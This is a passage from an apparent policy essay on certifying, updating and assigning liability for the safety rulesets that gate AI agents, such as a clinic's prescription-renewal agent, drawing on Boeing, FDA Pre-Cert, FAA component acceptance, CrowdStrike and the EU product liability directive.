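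The representatives also depended on Boeing for their careers, even more than the auditors in Gujarat depended on any one client, because the auditors could find others. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. A certifier could make the same mistake if it approved a rule as a minor safeguard and the supplier later gave that rule a much larger role.

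Democratic staff wrote the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure report, which examined delegation only at Boeing. It does not show that delegation always fails. US airlines had just one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while manufacturers did much of the certification work. But delegation failed on a new feature that could bring down an aircraft, the kind of case the FAA was supposed to keep for itself.

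The investigation led to a bipartisan law that Congress passed in December 2020, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General’s Second Report* (2021). The law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can operate critical flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must now approve each new representative, and a manufacturer's managers may not interfere with the representatives' work.

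The results have been mixed. In February 2021, the inspector general reported that the FAA had dealt with many of the deficiencies, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). But the agency still didn't oversee Boeing's representatives thoroughly and was short of engineers, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations. Three years later, an expert panel set up by the new law found that Boeing had fewer opportunities to retaliate against its representatives but could still do so through their pay.

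In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. That was a manufacturing fault, so it provides little evidence about whether the reforms have improved how designs are approved, but it suggests that Boeing's internal checks were still weak. The FAA took over the final safety check of each new 737 MAX in 2019 and began handing part of that work back to Boeing in September 2025.

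### FDA's attempt to certify software firms

FDA began its Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot in 2017. Software makers can release an update in days, and FDA wanted to know whether it could examine a company thoroughly once and then ask less about each product.

FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* outlines a design in which FDA would first appraise the company's "culture of quality and organizational excellence". FDA would then decide whether a particular product needed a review before sale and, if so, carry out a shorter one. After launch, data from real use would have to confirm that the product was safe and effective.

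The pilot had only nine participants because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires a federal agency to get approval from the White House budget office before it puts identical questions to ten or more people or companies. FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) explains that the agency also limited the trial to De Novo requests, the route for new kinds of device, so it had few products to test.

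FDA tried the idea first on applications it had already decided, then on new ones that also went through the normal review. Reviewers could work with either a simple statement that the company was certified or a detailed report of the appraisal. Summaries of intermediate length worked worst because they left reviewers with more questions than answers. FDA had not set its criteria before the first appraisals, and the results were too vague to support decisions about products.

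Some of FDA's findings would help a certifier of ruleset suppliers. FDA found that evidence of how a company's processes worked over time was more informative than its written procedures alone. It collected 250 possible measures, in categories that included complaints, defects, repeat tests after a change, and rollbacks. In a rollback, a company withdraws an update and restores the old version. A supplier that often has to roll back its rules probably tests them poorly. But counting rollbacks could mislead a certifier if it discouraged suppliers from withdrawing bad updates.

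FDA also concluded from the pilot that appraising a company could not replace separate reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. Those reviews were particularly valuable for new and higher-risk devices. So even an excellent supplier's potassium rule would need its own clinical evidence.

FDA ended the Pre-Cert pilot in September 2022 and said it could not carry out the plan without a new law. One reason was that a De Novo decision sets requirements for every similar device that follows, so special terms for a certified company would also have applied to competitors that FDA had never appraised. FDA also could not compel participants to provide information beyond what the law already required. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* quotes an expert who had warned the agency early on about its legal powers and felt vindicated.

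Three months after the pilot ended, Congress authorized FDA to clear change control plans instead, so even a company with a perfect record has to apply for each product.

### A separate framework for academic medical centres

Scott Gottlieb, who was FDA commissioner when Pre-Cert began, made a narrower proposal in 2026. It concerns AI tools that some academic medical centres, the large hospitals attached to medical schools, develop and use for their own patients. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he wants Congress to create a specific framework for these tools. He argues in *JAMA Health Forum* that regulators should neither treat them as commercial medical devices nor leave them unregulated.

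The three experts whom RAPS interviewed supported the plan. Some hospitals have complained about the current position. UC San Diego's health innovation centre writes in its *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that FDA's guidance has caused confusion about which AI tools count as devices, and that health systems hesitate to adopt tools whose status is unclear. It adds that researchers can face stricter scrutiny than the companies that sell record systems, even when the two groups' models do the same job.

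Gottlieb has argued for lighter regulation before. *Gottlieb* (Craven, 2025) reports an earlier article in which the former commissioner said that FDA's treatment of some AI tools in medical records might conflict with Congress's intent. Gottlieb also has a financial interest in the field. In early 2025, Healthcare Dive described the former commissioner as a partner in a venture capital firm and a board member of Tempus AI, which sells medical AI. This is a reason to want support for the argument from people without such ties, though it does not make the argument wrong.

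Unlike a customer, a centre that wrote its own ruleset could read every rule, test the rules on its own patients, and ask the clinicians who wrote them why a threshold was there. In Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade*, an expert uses the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool that warns hospitals of a dangerous reaction to infection, to show why local testing matters. The vendor's good results did not guarantee good results in a particular hospital's patients.

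The same lesson limits how far such a framework could extend. Good results with one centre's patients are weak evidence that its rules would work at a small rural hospital. The proposal also covers AI that a centre develops and uses itself, so it would not obviously help a hospital that buys a ruleset. If a centre checked its own work, staff who objected to a profitable or prestigious project would need protection, as Boeing's representatives did.

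### Speed, knowledge and conflicts of interest

Self-certification is faster than review by FDA or a notified body, which can take months, but some delay is useful. The SEC concluded that a second check of the new code could have prevented Knight's loss, and such a check might have taken an hour. A firm that approves its own rules could require a second person to confirm each release and still keep most of its speed.

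Self-certification's advantage in knowledge is less certain than it looks. Knight's staff had the 97 emails and Boeing's had the simulator result, but the people whose approval counted did not use that information. Knight's chief executive relied on eight colleagues who were also mistaken, and the FAA relied on employees who had no duty to report what they knew. Self-certification therefore needs a way for bad news to reach whoever signs. For a ruleset, the supplier could be required to disclose every failed test, and the deployer every harmful action that the gate allowed.

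Conflicts of interest were a more obvious problem at Boeing than at Knight. Boeing saved money by avoiding extra certification and training, while Knight saved very little by leaving old code on a server. Better incentives might have helped Boeing's representatives speak up. Knight needed someone to ask what its checks did not cover, and a chief executive's signature did not lead anyone to do so.

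### Can a deployer certify rules it cannot read?

Some suppliers will want to keep their rules secret. Competitors could copy them, and a fraudster who knew that a bank's gate escalates payments above 1,000 could send 999. If the clinic bought its five rules from such a supplier, it could send requests to the gate and see the decisions, but it could not read the rules.

It could still learn a lot by submitting invented requests. To test a hidden R2, it could request 40 mg and 41 mg of lisinopril. To test a hidden R3, it could pair each of its three drugs with 2,000 other medicines and compare the 6,000 answers with the official labels. At ten milliseconds a decision, that would take a minute.

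This method becomes impractical when a rule depends on many facts. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a patient have more than a billion combinations, which would take about four months to test at the same speed. Forty would take almost 350 years. Any one of those combinations could contain a dangerous exception. Power Peg, for example, did nothing for nine years until a particular switch activated it on a server that still held the old code. Tests with ordinary orders would probably have missed it, but someone who read the code could have found it.

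The clinic can therefore honestly sign some statements and not others.

| Statement | Can the clinic sign it without seeing the rules? |
|---|---|
| Every renewal passes through the gate | Yes, if it has checked the agent's connections and compared pharmacy records with the gate's log |
| The gate blocks lisinopril above 40 mg in the cases tested | Yes |
| The gate misses at most 1% of unsafe renewals | Only if it caught all of about 300 independent, representative ones |
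| The rules contain no dangerous exception | No |
| The rules comply with the clinical guideline | No, unless someone independent has read them and reported to the clinic |

Few chief executives could follow a broker's code, and a hospital director may know little about potassium, but signers can have someone competent check the rules for them. A secret ruleset prevents this. The supplier could allow a check without publishing the rules by letting an independent pharmacist and a software engineer read them under a confidentiality agreement. Their report would have to name the gaps they found, because with only an assurance the clinic would again be relying on someone's word.

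The market access rule suggests how to treat a supplier that refuses even this. SEC staff require a broker that uses bought-in checks to investigate them and have exclusive control of them, but do not list access to the code as a condition. They also let the broker add checks it does not control, provided the required ones are in place. Similarly, the clinic could run a secret ruleset as an extra safeguard and certify only the rules that it, or someone working for it, has examined.

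## Version control and notice of change between supplier and user

A review or test of a supplier's rules covers only one version. If the supplier later changes a rule, the findings may no longer apply. The same is true if the agent's developer switches to a new language model or the clinic changes a setting, even though the supplier's file stays the same.

### What a certificate has to identify

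A certificate for the clinic's ruleset would need at least four entries.

| Entry | Example for the clinic | What a change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Ruleset release | bp-renewal 1.0, with the hash of its file | A new rule could block safe renewals |
| Agent and model version | The agent's release number and the exact version of its language model | A new model could stop asking about dizziness |
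| Tool connections | The links to the clinic's records and the pharmacy network | The gate could receive an incomplete medicine list |
| Local settings | R4 accepts potassium tests up to 12 months old | The clinic could extend the limit to 24 months |

Small errors in lists and settings can matter. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults in hospital drug alerts involving how a patient takes a drug. Some alerts fired wrongly and others failed to fire. A common cause was a list that included routes, such as applying a cream to the skin, that don't carry the drug through the whole body. Testing only the alert's logic would probably miss this kind of error, because the mistake is in a list the alert uses.

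Testing every combination soon becomes expensive. If a supplier has four ruleset releases in use and its customers run three models and five kinds of tool connection, there are 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 combinations. Three settings that each customer can switch on or off would raise the number to 480.

Even without the settings, each new ruleset release adds 15 combinations and each new model adds 20. Suppose each combination needs 300 test conversations and a clinician takes two minutes to judge each one. Testing a new ruleset release would then take 150 clinician hours, so weekly releases would need about four clinicians working full time. Software can check the fixed rules in seconds, so most of the time goes to testing how the agent talks to patients.

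Testing each part once would take only 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 sets of tests. But parts that work separately can still fail together. If a record system sends the amount in each tablet but R2 is written for the total daily dose, R2 will let through a patient who takes three 20 mg tablets of lisinopril a day. To certify a part once, the certifier therefore has to record the assumptions built into that part about the others.

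### Reusable components in aviation

Aviation already has a procedure for this. The FAA advisory circular *Reusable Software Components* (2004) covers software, such as an operating system, that one company writes and others build into aircraft equipment. It describes one acceptable way to comply and is not compulsory.

For each objective in DO-178B, an aviation software standard, the component's developer states whether its own evidence earns full, partial or no credit, what it assumes about how others will use the component, and what work remains for them. The integrator, the company that builds the component into its equipment, must complete that work and show that the assumptions hold. If an assumption fails, the integrator gets no credit for the objective that depends on it.

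The supplier of the clinic's ruleset could draw up a similar table.

| Claim | Credit for the supplier's evidence | Assumption | Work left to the agent's developer and the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2 blocks doses above the maximum | Full | The gate receives the total daily dose in milligrams | None, once they have confirmed the assumption |
| R3 blocks the interactions on the supplier's list | Partial | The patient confirmed the medicine list that day | Test the medicine list with the clinic's own records |
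| R5 escalates new symptoms | Partial | The agent asks every patient about symptoms | Test the agent's conversations |
| No renewal bypasses the gate | None | – | Look for other routes to the pharmacy |

The supplier could then test the text of each release once, and customers would repeat their own checks only if the release changed an assumption. A release that added one drug to R3 might need one full set of tests instead of 15, plus a quick check by each customer that the new file loads and runs.

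The FAA writes an acceptance letter for a component only after certifying a first product that contains it. Later integrators can rely on the letter without another FAA review of the component's evidence if the component is unchanged, they stay within its stated limits, and no new safety concern arises. The letter does not approve the component for any other product, and each integrator must still show that its own system is safe.

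The circular also requires the developer to disclose known faults it has not fixed and to keep a list of everyone who uses the component. Users must report problems to the developer and the FAA. A developer that wants to protect its source code can place it in escrow instead of giving it to customers, but the FAA must be able to inspect everything. A ruleset certifier could adopt all these terms.

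The circular's treatment of changes suits rulesets less well. Any change to the component ends its acceptance, and the developer must analyse the effects of the change and seek acceptance again as part of a product's certification. Projects that use the component at the same time must all run the same configuration to get credit. These conditions are reasonable for an operating system that changes every few years, but not for rules that change every week. A certifier could instead let acceptance continue when an update needs no new data, changes no assumption and passes agreed tests.

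It is unclear how well the procedure has worked in aviation. Soon after the procedure began, Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) reported that companies were still weighing its cost against uncertain benefits. The FAA still lists the circular as active, but that does not show how many companies use it.

### Device master files

The FDA does not accept components in this way, but it lets their suppliers submit confidential evidence in a device master file. The FDA's *Device Master Files* explains that the supplier gives each customer a letter authorising the FDA to consult the file when reviewing that customer's device. The customer need not see the file. Morrison Foerster's *4 Questions About the FDA's Approach to Generative AI* (2026) compares this to a company that makes gel capsules for drugs and does not want to reveal its manufacturing process.

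A ruleset supplier could file its rules, test results and known faults. FDA has no specific requirements for what a file contains, but it may inspect the supplier's operations. An inaccurate file can harm the customer's application. Once FDA has approved a device using the file, the supplier cannot withdraw its authorisation. FDA also tells suppliers to notify customers before changing a product, because a customer could otherwise sell a device that differs from the one FDA approved. It does not specify how much notice to give.

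In its discussion paper, FDA considers extending these files to foundation models. According to Hall Render, a file could describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures, its safety guardrails, and whether audit logs are available. Innolitics reports that FDA also wants "update notification commitments". Before clearing a device, FDA could then check whether the device maker would learn of a new model version in time to test it.

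Filing would be voluntary and, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) points out, would not authorise the model for any device. FDA's paper acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information (quoted in Innolitics). A ruleset supplier would have a stronger incentive because regulated companies are its main customers, while medical device makers may be a small part of a model developer's business. But the clinic would gain less than FDA, since it still could not read the rules and FDA would not have approved them separately.

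### How to release an update

Suppose the supplier of the clinic's ruleset wants R3 to block lisinopril for patients who take trimethoprim, an antibiotic that can also raise potassium. Version 1.0 does not include this interaction, so a patient who takes both can get a renewal. The figures below are invented.

The supplier names the new file bp-renewal 1.1, calculates its hash and adds a digital signature, a code that only someone with the supplier's secret key can produce. The clinic's gate checks the signature and rejects a file that anyone else has written or altered. The signature does not show that the rules are correct. Mavračić's proposed Policy Cards include a section on who must approve changes, and software can list the differences between two versions of a card. Mavračić mentions cryptographic attestations only as a possible extension.

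The supplier then writes a change note organised by the effect on safety.

| Effect | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|
| Newly blocked | Lisinopril renewals for patients with trimethoprim on their medicine list |
| Newly escalated | None |
| Newly allowed | None |
| New data required | None |
| Assumptions changed | None |

The clinic can tell from this note that the release loosens no rule but could leave some patients without tablets. If FDA has authorised the agent, its maker can also use the note to check whether the change control plan covers the release.

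The supplier then runs regression tests. It reruns its old test cases, adds new ones with trimethoprim, and replays 10,000 past requests from one clinic through both versions. Twelve decisions change from allow to block. A clinician reviews them and confirms that all 12 patients were taking both drugs.

The supplier then runs version 1.1 silently at a second clinic for two weeks while version 1.0 still makes the decisions. Out of 1,000 renewals, version 1.1 would have blocked 11 that version 1.0 allowed. Ten of those 11 patients had finished their antibiotic months earlier. This problem did not show up in the replay because the first clinic removes finished courses from its medicine lists and the second does not.

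The supplier therefore abandons version 1.1 and rewrites the rule to count trimethoprim only until two weeks after the course ends. If the end date is missing, the gate escalates the renewal. The rule now needs data that version 1.0 did not use, so the supplier calls the release version 2.0 to warn customers that they must check their connections again. Four of the five kinds of connection supply the end date. Customers with the fifth can accept the extra escalations or wait until the agent's developer adds the date.

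Version 2.0 goes first to 1% of renewals, then to 10%, then to the rest, with a pause after each stage. The first stage should include every kind of connection, because a fault in one may never appear at a clinic that uses another. It should also include at least 300 renewals, which gives a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one renewal in 100. A staged release works well for finding crashes and sudden increases in blocks, but a missed block could go unnoticed at every stage.

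Each gate keeps the previous version so that the clinic can restore it within minutes. Restoring version 1.0 would bring back the original danger, so until the supplier releases a corrected version, the clinic should send lisinopril patients who have recently taken trimethoprim to a clinician. If version 2.0 has a serious fault, the supplier can withdraw it and tell every customer to stop using it, so the supplier needs an up-to-date list of customers. Neither step cancels prescriptions that have already gone to a pharmacy. The clinic would have to find those in the gate's log and contact the patients.

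Staged releases and rollbacks keep several versions in use at once, which increases the number of combinations. The supplier can limit this by supporting only two releases at a time and giving each an expiry date. When a release expires, the gate could escalate every renewal, because operating without rules would be much more dangerous.

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

Computer security companies have to update their rules quickly because attackers keep changing their methods. CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New program code went through automated and manual tests, then to the company's own computers, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The other kind of update changed the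 rules that determine what behaviour Falcon looks for. Staff tested each new type of rule, but later rules of that type needed only to pass an automated validator before release, and customers could not choose to stay on an older version of the rules.

On July 19, 2024, a new CrowdStrike rule file made Windows computers crash. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices, or less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many computers kept crashing before they could download the corrected file, so people had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were online again by July 29.

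Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured the outage's effect on American hospitals by checking whether their systems responded over the internet. They detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%). Of the 1,098 affected services, 239 were directly involved in patient care, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring fetuses. Most hospitals recovered within six hours, but about 8% of the timed outages lasted more than 48 hours. The researchers could not confirm from outside that staff had lost access to a particular system, and they did not measure injuries. Still, the study is good evidence that one faulty rule file can disrupt many hospitals at once.

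CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that had existed since February. The company had introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The tests and the first four releases accepted any value in the 21st field, so Falcon never tried to read one. One of two new rules released on July 19 required a particular value in that field. The validator passed the rule because it was written as if Falcon supplied 21 values. Falcon then tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

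The company listed six findings and a remedy for each.

| Finding | Remedy | Equivalent for the clinic's ruleset |
|---|---|---|
| No check compared the number of fields with the number of values supplied | Check this when building the program | Compare the data each rule needs with what each connection sends |
| Falcon tried to read a value that did not exist | Make Falcon check before it reads | Escalate the renewal if data is missing |
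| The 12 automated test cases accepted any value in the 21st field | Test every field with a specific value | Test R3 with real medicine lists as well as empty ones |
| The validator assumed 21 values | Correct the validator | Give the testing software files with known errors |
| Staff did not run each new rule in Falcon before release | Run every new rule there | Run every release in the real gate |
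| The release was not staged | Release in stages and let customers choose when and where to install | Start with a few clinics |

CrowdStrike also promised release notes for rule content and hired two outside firms to review its code. The company wrote this account itself, but most of the findings reflect badly on its procedures, which makes them more credible.

CrowdStrike says it released the rules that triggered the failure partly because the first four releases had worked, but none of those had used the 21st field. Similarly, 10,000 renewals without an error would not show whether a rule works if that rule had never fired.

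Certification did not help either. CrowdStrike puts each version of Falcon through a Microsoft certification programme, using the latest rule files available at the time, so the certificate for a version released in February could not cover a rule file written in July.

CrowdStrike stresses that its rule content is configuration data, not program code, but the content still caused the crash. The distinction therefore does not justify lighter checks for safety rulesets, most of which are also configuration data. If CrowdStrike had staged the release by first sending the file to 1% of the machines that eventually crashed and waiting two hours, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

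### Acting too quickly and too slowly

Late updates can also cause harm. The WannaCry cyberattack of May 2017 spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* reports that admissions fell significantly at infected hospitals in the British National Health Service, and that five hospitals had to divert emergency patients. It reports no increase in deaths but calls mortality a crude measure of harm.

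A rough calculation can help a supplier decide how long to test an urgent update. Suppose its customers renew 10,000 prescriptions a day and a newly discovered danger affects one in 5,000. Each day of testing then allows two more dangerous renewals. Suppose also that the untested update has a 2% chance of a fault that stops all renewals for a day. If 5% of the delayed patients run out of tablets, such a fault would leave 500 people without them.

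If one day of testing reduces the chance of the fault to 0.5%, it prevents an average of 7.5 patients from running out (1.5% of 500) but allows two dangerous renewals. That is worthwhile if a dangerous renewal is less than about four times as bad as a patient running out. Two weeks of silent running would be hard to justify, because it would allow 28 dangerous renewals and could prevent at most ten patients from running out.

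The supplier can avoid much of this conflict by building and testing in advance a switch that escalates every renewal affected by a new danger. The clinic could then turn it on within minutes, giving the supplier time to test a permanent rule. This works best if the danger affects few patients, such as those who take a particular antibiotic.

For an urgent release, the supplier can shorten silent running but should not skip the signature check, the regression tests or a run in the real gate, which may take only minutes. CrowdStrike's faulty file would very likely have crashed the first test computer that used it. The supplier can also keep the staged release but shorten each pause to an hour.

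### Changes the supplier does not start

A ruleset can become unsafe even when nobody edits it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists several causes of faulty hospital alerts, including changes in clinical recommendations, staff workflows, other software and hospital policy. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* cites a 2016 analysis which found that malfunctions in this kind of software were widespread and that hospitals' testing and monitoring did not catch them before they reached users.

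A new language model is a particular problem because its supplier may be neither the agent's developer nor the ruleset supplier. If the gate uses a model to look for new symptoms in a patient's messages, an updated model might no longer recognise "a bit wobbly" as dizziness. R5 would then miss Dennis's symptom even though the ruleset's hash had not changed.

Covington reports that FDA is asking how device makers can detect and respond to such updates, for example through contracts or technical controls. A contract can fix the model version and require notice before the model company changes or retires it. Hall Render also recommends looking at audit rights, incident response and contingency plans. One technical control, which Innolitics suggested to FDA in 2024, is for makers to repeat a fixed test every night to catch unannounced changes.

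For the clinic, such a test might consist of 200 messages that the current model classifies correctly. The test would have a 98% chance of catching at least one error if a new model misread 2% of messages like these, but only an 18% chance if it misread one in 1,000. Repeating the same 200 messages the next night would add little, so the developer should regularly replace some of them.

Each kind of change needs someone to watch for it.

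| Change | Who should detect it | How |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The agent's developer | Contractual notice and a nightly test |
| New warning on a drug label | The ruleset supplier | Daily check of official label changes |
| New law | The clinic for its own state, with the supplier tracking laws that affect many customers | Legal review |
| Update to the record system | The clinic's technical staff, with the agent's developer | A fictitious patient whose renewal the gate should block, submitted before and after the update |
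| New clinic policy or setting | The clinic | A change record sent to the supplier |

Having the supplier watch drug labels makes sense because one team can do it for every customer. But customers could miss new warnings if the supplier goes out of business. The FAA's circular addresses this risk by requiring the component's developer to maintain the information needed to support later changes. A ruleset contract could similarly require the supplier to place its rules, test cases and sources in escrow, and the clinic would need to know who would take over.

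A notice is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Nobody at Knight Capital acted on its 97 emails. The supplier, the developer and the clinic should each name a person to receive notices and agree on how quickly that person must respond. If nobody at the clinic responds to an urgent warning in time, the gate could automatically escalate the affected renewals.

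## Who is liable when a certified ruleset fails

Suppose the supplier of the clinic's ruleset releases version 2.1, which replaces R3's list of drug interactions with a longer one from a data company. The new list omits spironolactone, the diuretic that Dennis takes. The supplier does not rerun its old test cases, one of which would have failed, and writes in its change note that the release allows nothing new. The certifier's procedure also requires a rerun, but its staff read the note and extend the certificate to version 2.1 without one. The agent's developer passes the release on to the clinic, which installs it.

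Dennis then asks for another 90 days of lisinopril. He has a recent, normal potassium result and no symptoms, so R4 and R5 pass, and the agent sends the renewal to the pharmacy. Five weeks later, his potassium rises so high that his heart stops. He survives but cannot work again, and his medical costs and lost income come to $1.2 million.

In a negligence claim, Dennis has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this injured him. In a product liability claim, he has to show that a product was defective, and he can sometimes win even if its maker was careful. Contracts mainly determine how the companies split the cost.

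### What each party owed Dennis

The supplier is the easiest to blame. It has no contract with Dennis, but negligence law does not require one, and rerunning the old cases would have taken minutes. It could still be liable even if every other supplier skipped such tests. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court still found a breach of duty, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards can carry legal weight for the same reason, as evidence of what a reasonable company does. A private standard for rulesets could therefore count against a supplier that ignored it, even if no law required compliance.

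The agent's developer chose the supplier and built the rules into its product. A careful developer would probably have tested them with one fictitious patient who takes both drugs. Failing to do so is more serious if the developer knew that the gate was the agent's only safeguard against drug interactions.

The clinic is liable for its employees' mistakes and must take reasonable care in choosing and running its equipment. The certificate helps the clinic show that care, since a small clinic can reasonably rely on specialists for a list of interactions. It helps less if it required the clinic to run a test after each update, or if staff saw the weekly number of actions blocked by R3 fall and did nothing.

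Suppose also that a clinician's name appears on every prescription the agent sends, but the clinician never saw Dennis's request. Malpractice claims normally require a doctor-patient relationship, and it is unclear whether lending a name to an agent creates one. Utah has promised not to pursue such physicians over their licences, but that does not prevent a lawsuit. If the gate had escalated the case and the clinician had approved it without reading the medicine list, Dennis would have an ordinary malpractice claim.

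In most American states, a company that sells prescription drugs or devices can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. The developer probably could not use this defence, because no doctor took part in Dennis's renewal.

### The EU's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It applies to products that go on the EU market or into service from December 9, 2026. The original text started a day later, so neither law covered products launched on December 9. *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed that gap in May.

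The directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Its preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book or "the mere source code of software", so a printed list of drug interactions would not be a product. R3 is different because the gate executes it, and executing software can cause damage. The supplier might still argue that its file is only data, but the directive also covers components, including intangible ones, and digital services that a product needs to work. One example in the preamble is a continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system, which closely resembles a feed of drug interactions.

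A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product is meant to prevent damage, the court must consider any failure to do so. The preamble's example is a smoke alarm, and a gate has a similar purpose. Not every missed block is a defect, because no gate can catch everything. But the public would surely expect a gate that checks for interactions to still block a dangerous one that an earlier version blocked.

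Dennis could claim the whole amount from the developer, as manufacturer of the product, or from the supplier, as manufacturer of a defective component. The clinic's carelessness would not reduce what the developer or supplier owes him, though his own might, for instance if he had hidden a medicine from the agent. The clinic would count as a manufacturer if it had built the agent for its own use. It might also count as one if it had substantially modified the product without the maker's consent, for example by switching off R3. The directive does not cover the clinician or the certifier, so Dennis would have to claim against them under national law.

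#### Updates and old products

Under the old law, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The new directive removes this defence when the defect comes from a software update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer keeps control if it can supply updates itself or through someone else, or if it consents to another company's updates. The developer therefore cannot defend itself by arguing that its agent was safe until the supplier released version 2.1. The supplier could not use this defence either if it discovered the omission and left it in place for a month.

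A "substantial modification" also restarts the ten-year period for most claims, because the law treats the modified product as newly launched. It can bring an older product under the new directive too, as the law firm blog Product Law Perspective (2026) notes. Where product safety law does not define the term, it means a change that the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, that alters the product's performance, purpose or type, and that creates or increases a hazard.

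If the clinic's agent went on sale in 2025 and its maker had planned for changes to R3's list, version 2.1 might not be a substantial modification. Dennis's claim could then fall under the 1985 law, which does not mention software. Oddly, a good change plan would then have spared the maker a new assessment and also kept the product under a law less favourable to patients.

#### Evidence and defences

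Dennis must prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. If he presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, such as the change note, the missing test results and the gate's log. The court must protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may read the rules, but a supplier cannot use secrecy to withhold the rules from the court. If a company fails to disclose required evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

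Fixed rules make proof fairly easy, because anyone can run Dennis's case through version 2.1 and see that R3 allows it. If a language model had instead misread a message about dizziness and the company had since replaced the model, nobody might be able to reproduce the mistake. When proof is excessively difficult, the directive requires the court to presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely. The company can rebut this presumption.

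| Defence under the directive | Would it help with version 2.1? |
|---|---|
| The defect arose after the product went on sale | No, because it came from an update under the maker's control |
| Compliance with a legal requirement caused the defect | Only if the law required a list without spironolactone |
| Scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect | No, because doctors have known about this interaction for decades |
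| The developer's design or instructions caused the defect (for the supplier only) | Only if, for example, the developer had insisted on the new list |

A certificate is not a defence. According to the preamble, the legal-requirement defence applies only if compliance is "precisely the reason" for the defect, and a notified body's approval of a ruleset does not oblige the supplier to leave out a drug. Breaking a mandatory safety rule hurts a company much more than obeying one helps it, because the court would presume a defect if the breach exposed Dennis to this danger.

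#### Financial losses and missing national laws

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. If a bank's trading agent lost a client's savings because the ruleset failed to block a trade, the client would have to claim under the contract or another law. The contract may offer little protection. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear losses from its AI agent.

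EU countries had to write the directive into national law by December 9. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). In late November, Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) still listed no bill before parliament in Austria or Bulgaria. Bulgaria's draft would apply retroactively if parliament adopts it late.

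The delay matters because a patient generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Dennis could ask an Austrian court to interpret existing law in line with the directive, or sue the state for its delay, but either would be harder than suing under a finished law. National versions will also differ. Reed Smith reports that Finland will not let manufacturers rely on the limits of scientific knowledge as a defence, and that the Finnish and Swedish drafts may make it easier to benefit from the presumptions.

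Claims against the clinic, the clinician and the certifier will vary even more, since they depend on each country's law of fault. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made some of these claims easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. The Italian MEP Brando Benifei argued for a new attempt in an October podcast with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Parliament divided over the idea.

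### Product or information: the American chart cases

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have long hesitated to treat information as a product. The closest precedents for a safety ruleset involve Jeppesen, which publishes charts showing pilots how to approach an airport when they cannot see the ground.

LexPlug's *Saloomey v. Jeppesen & Co* describes a Jeppesen chart that wrongly showed a full instrument landing system at Martinsburg. The airport had only the part that keeps an aircraft in line with the runway, not the part that gives its height. A pilot who relied on the chart flew into a ridge while correctly lined up, and all three people on board died. The jury found against Jeppesen. In 1983, a federal appeals court agreed that the charts were products, largely because Jeppesen mass-produced them for people who had to rely on them.

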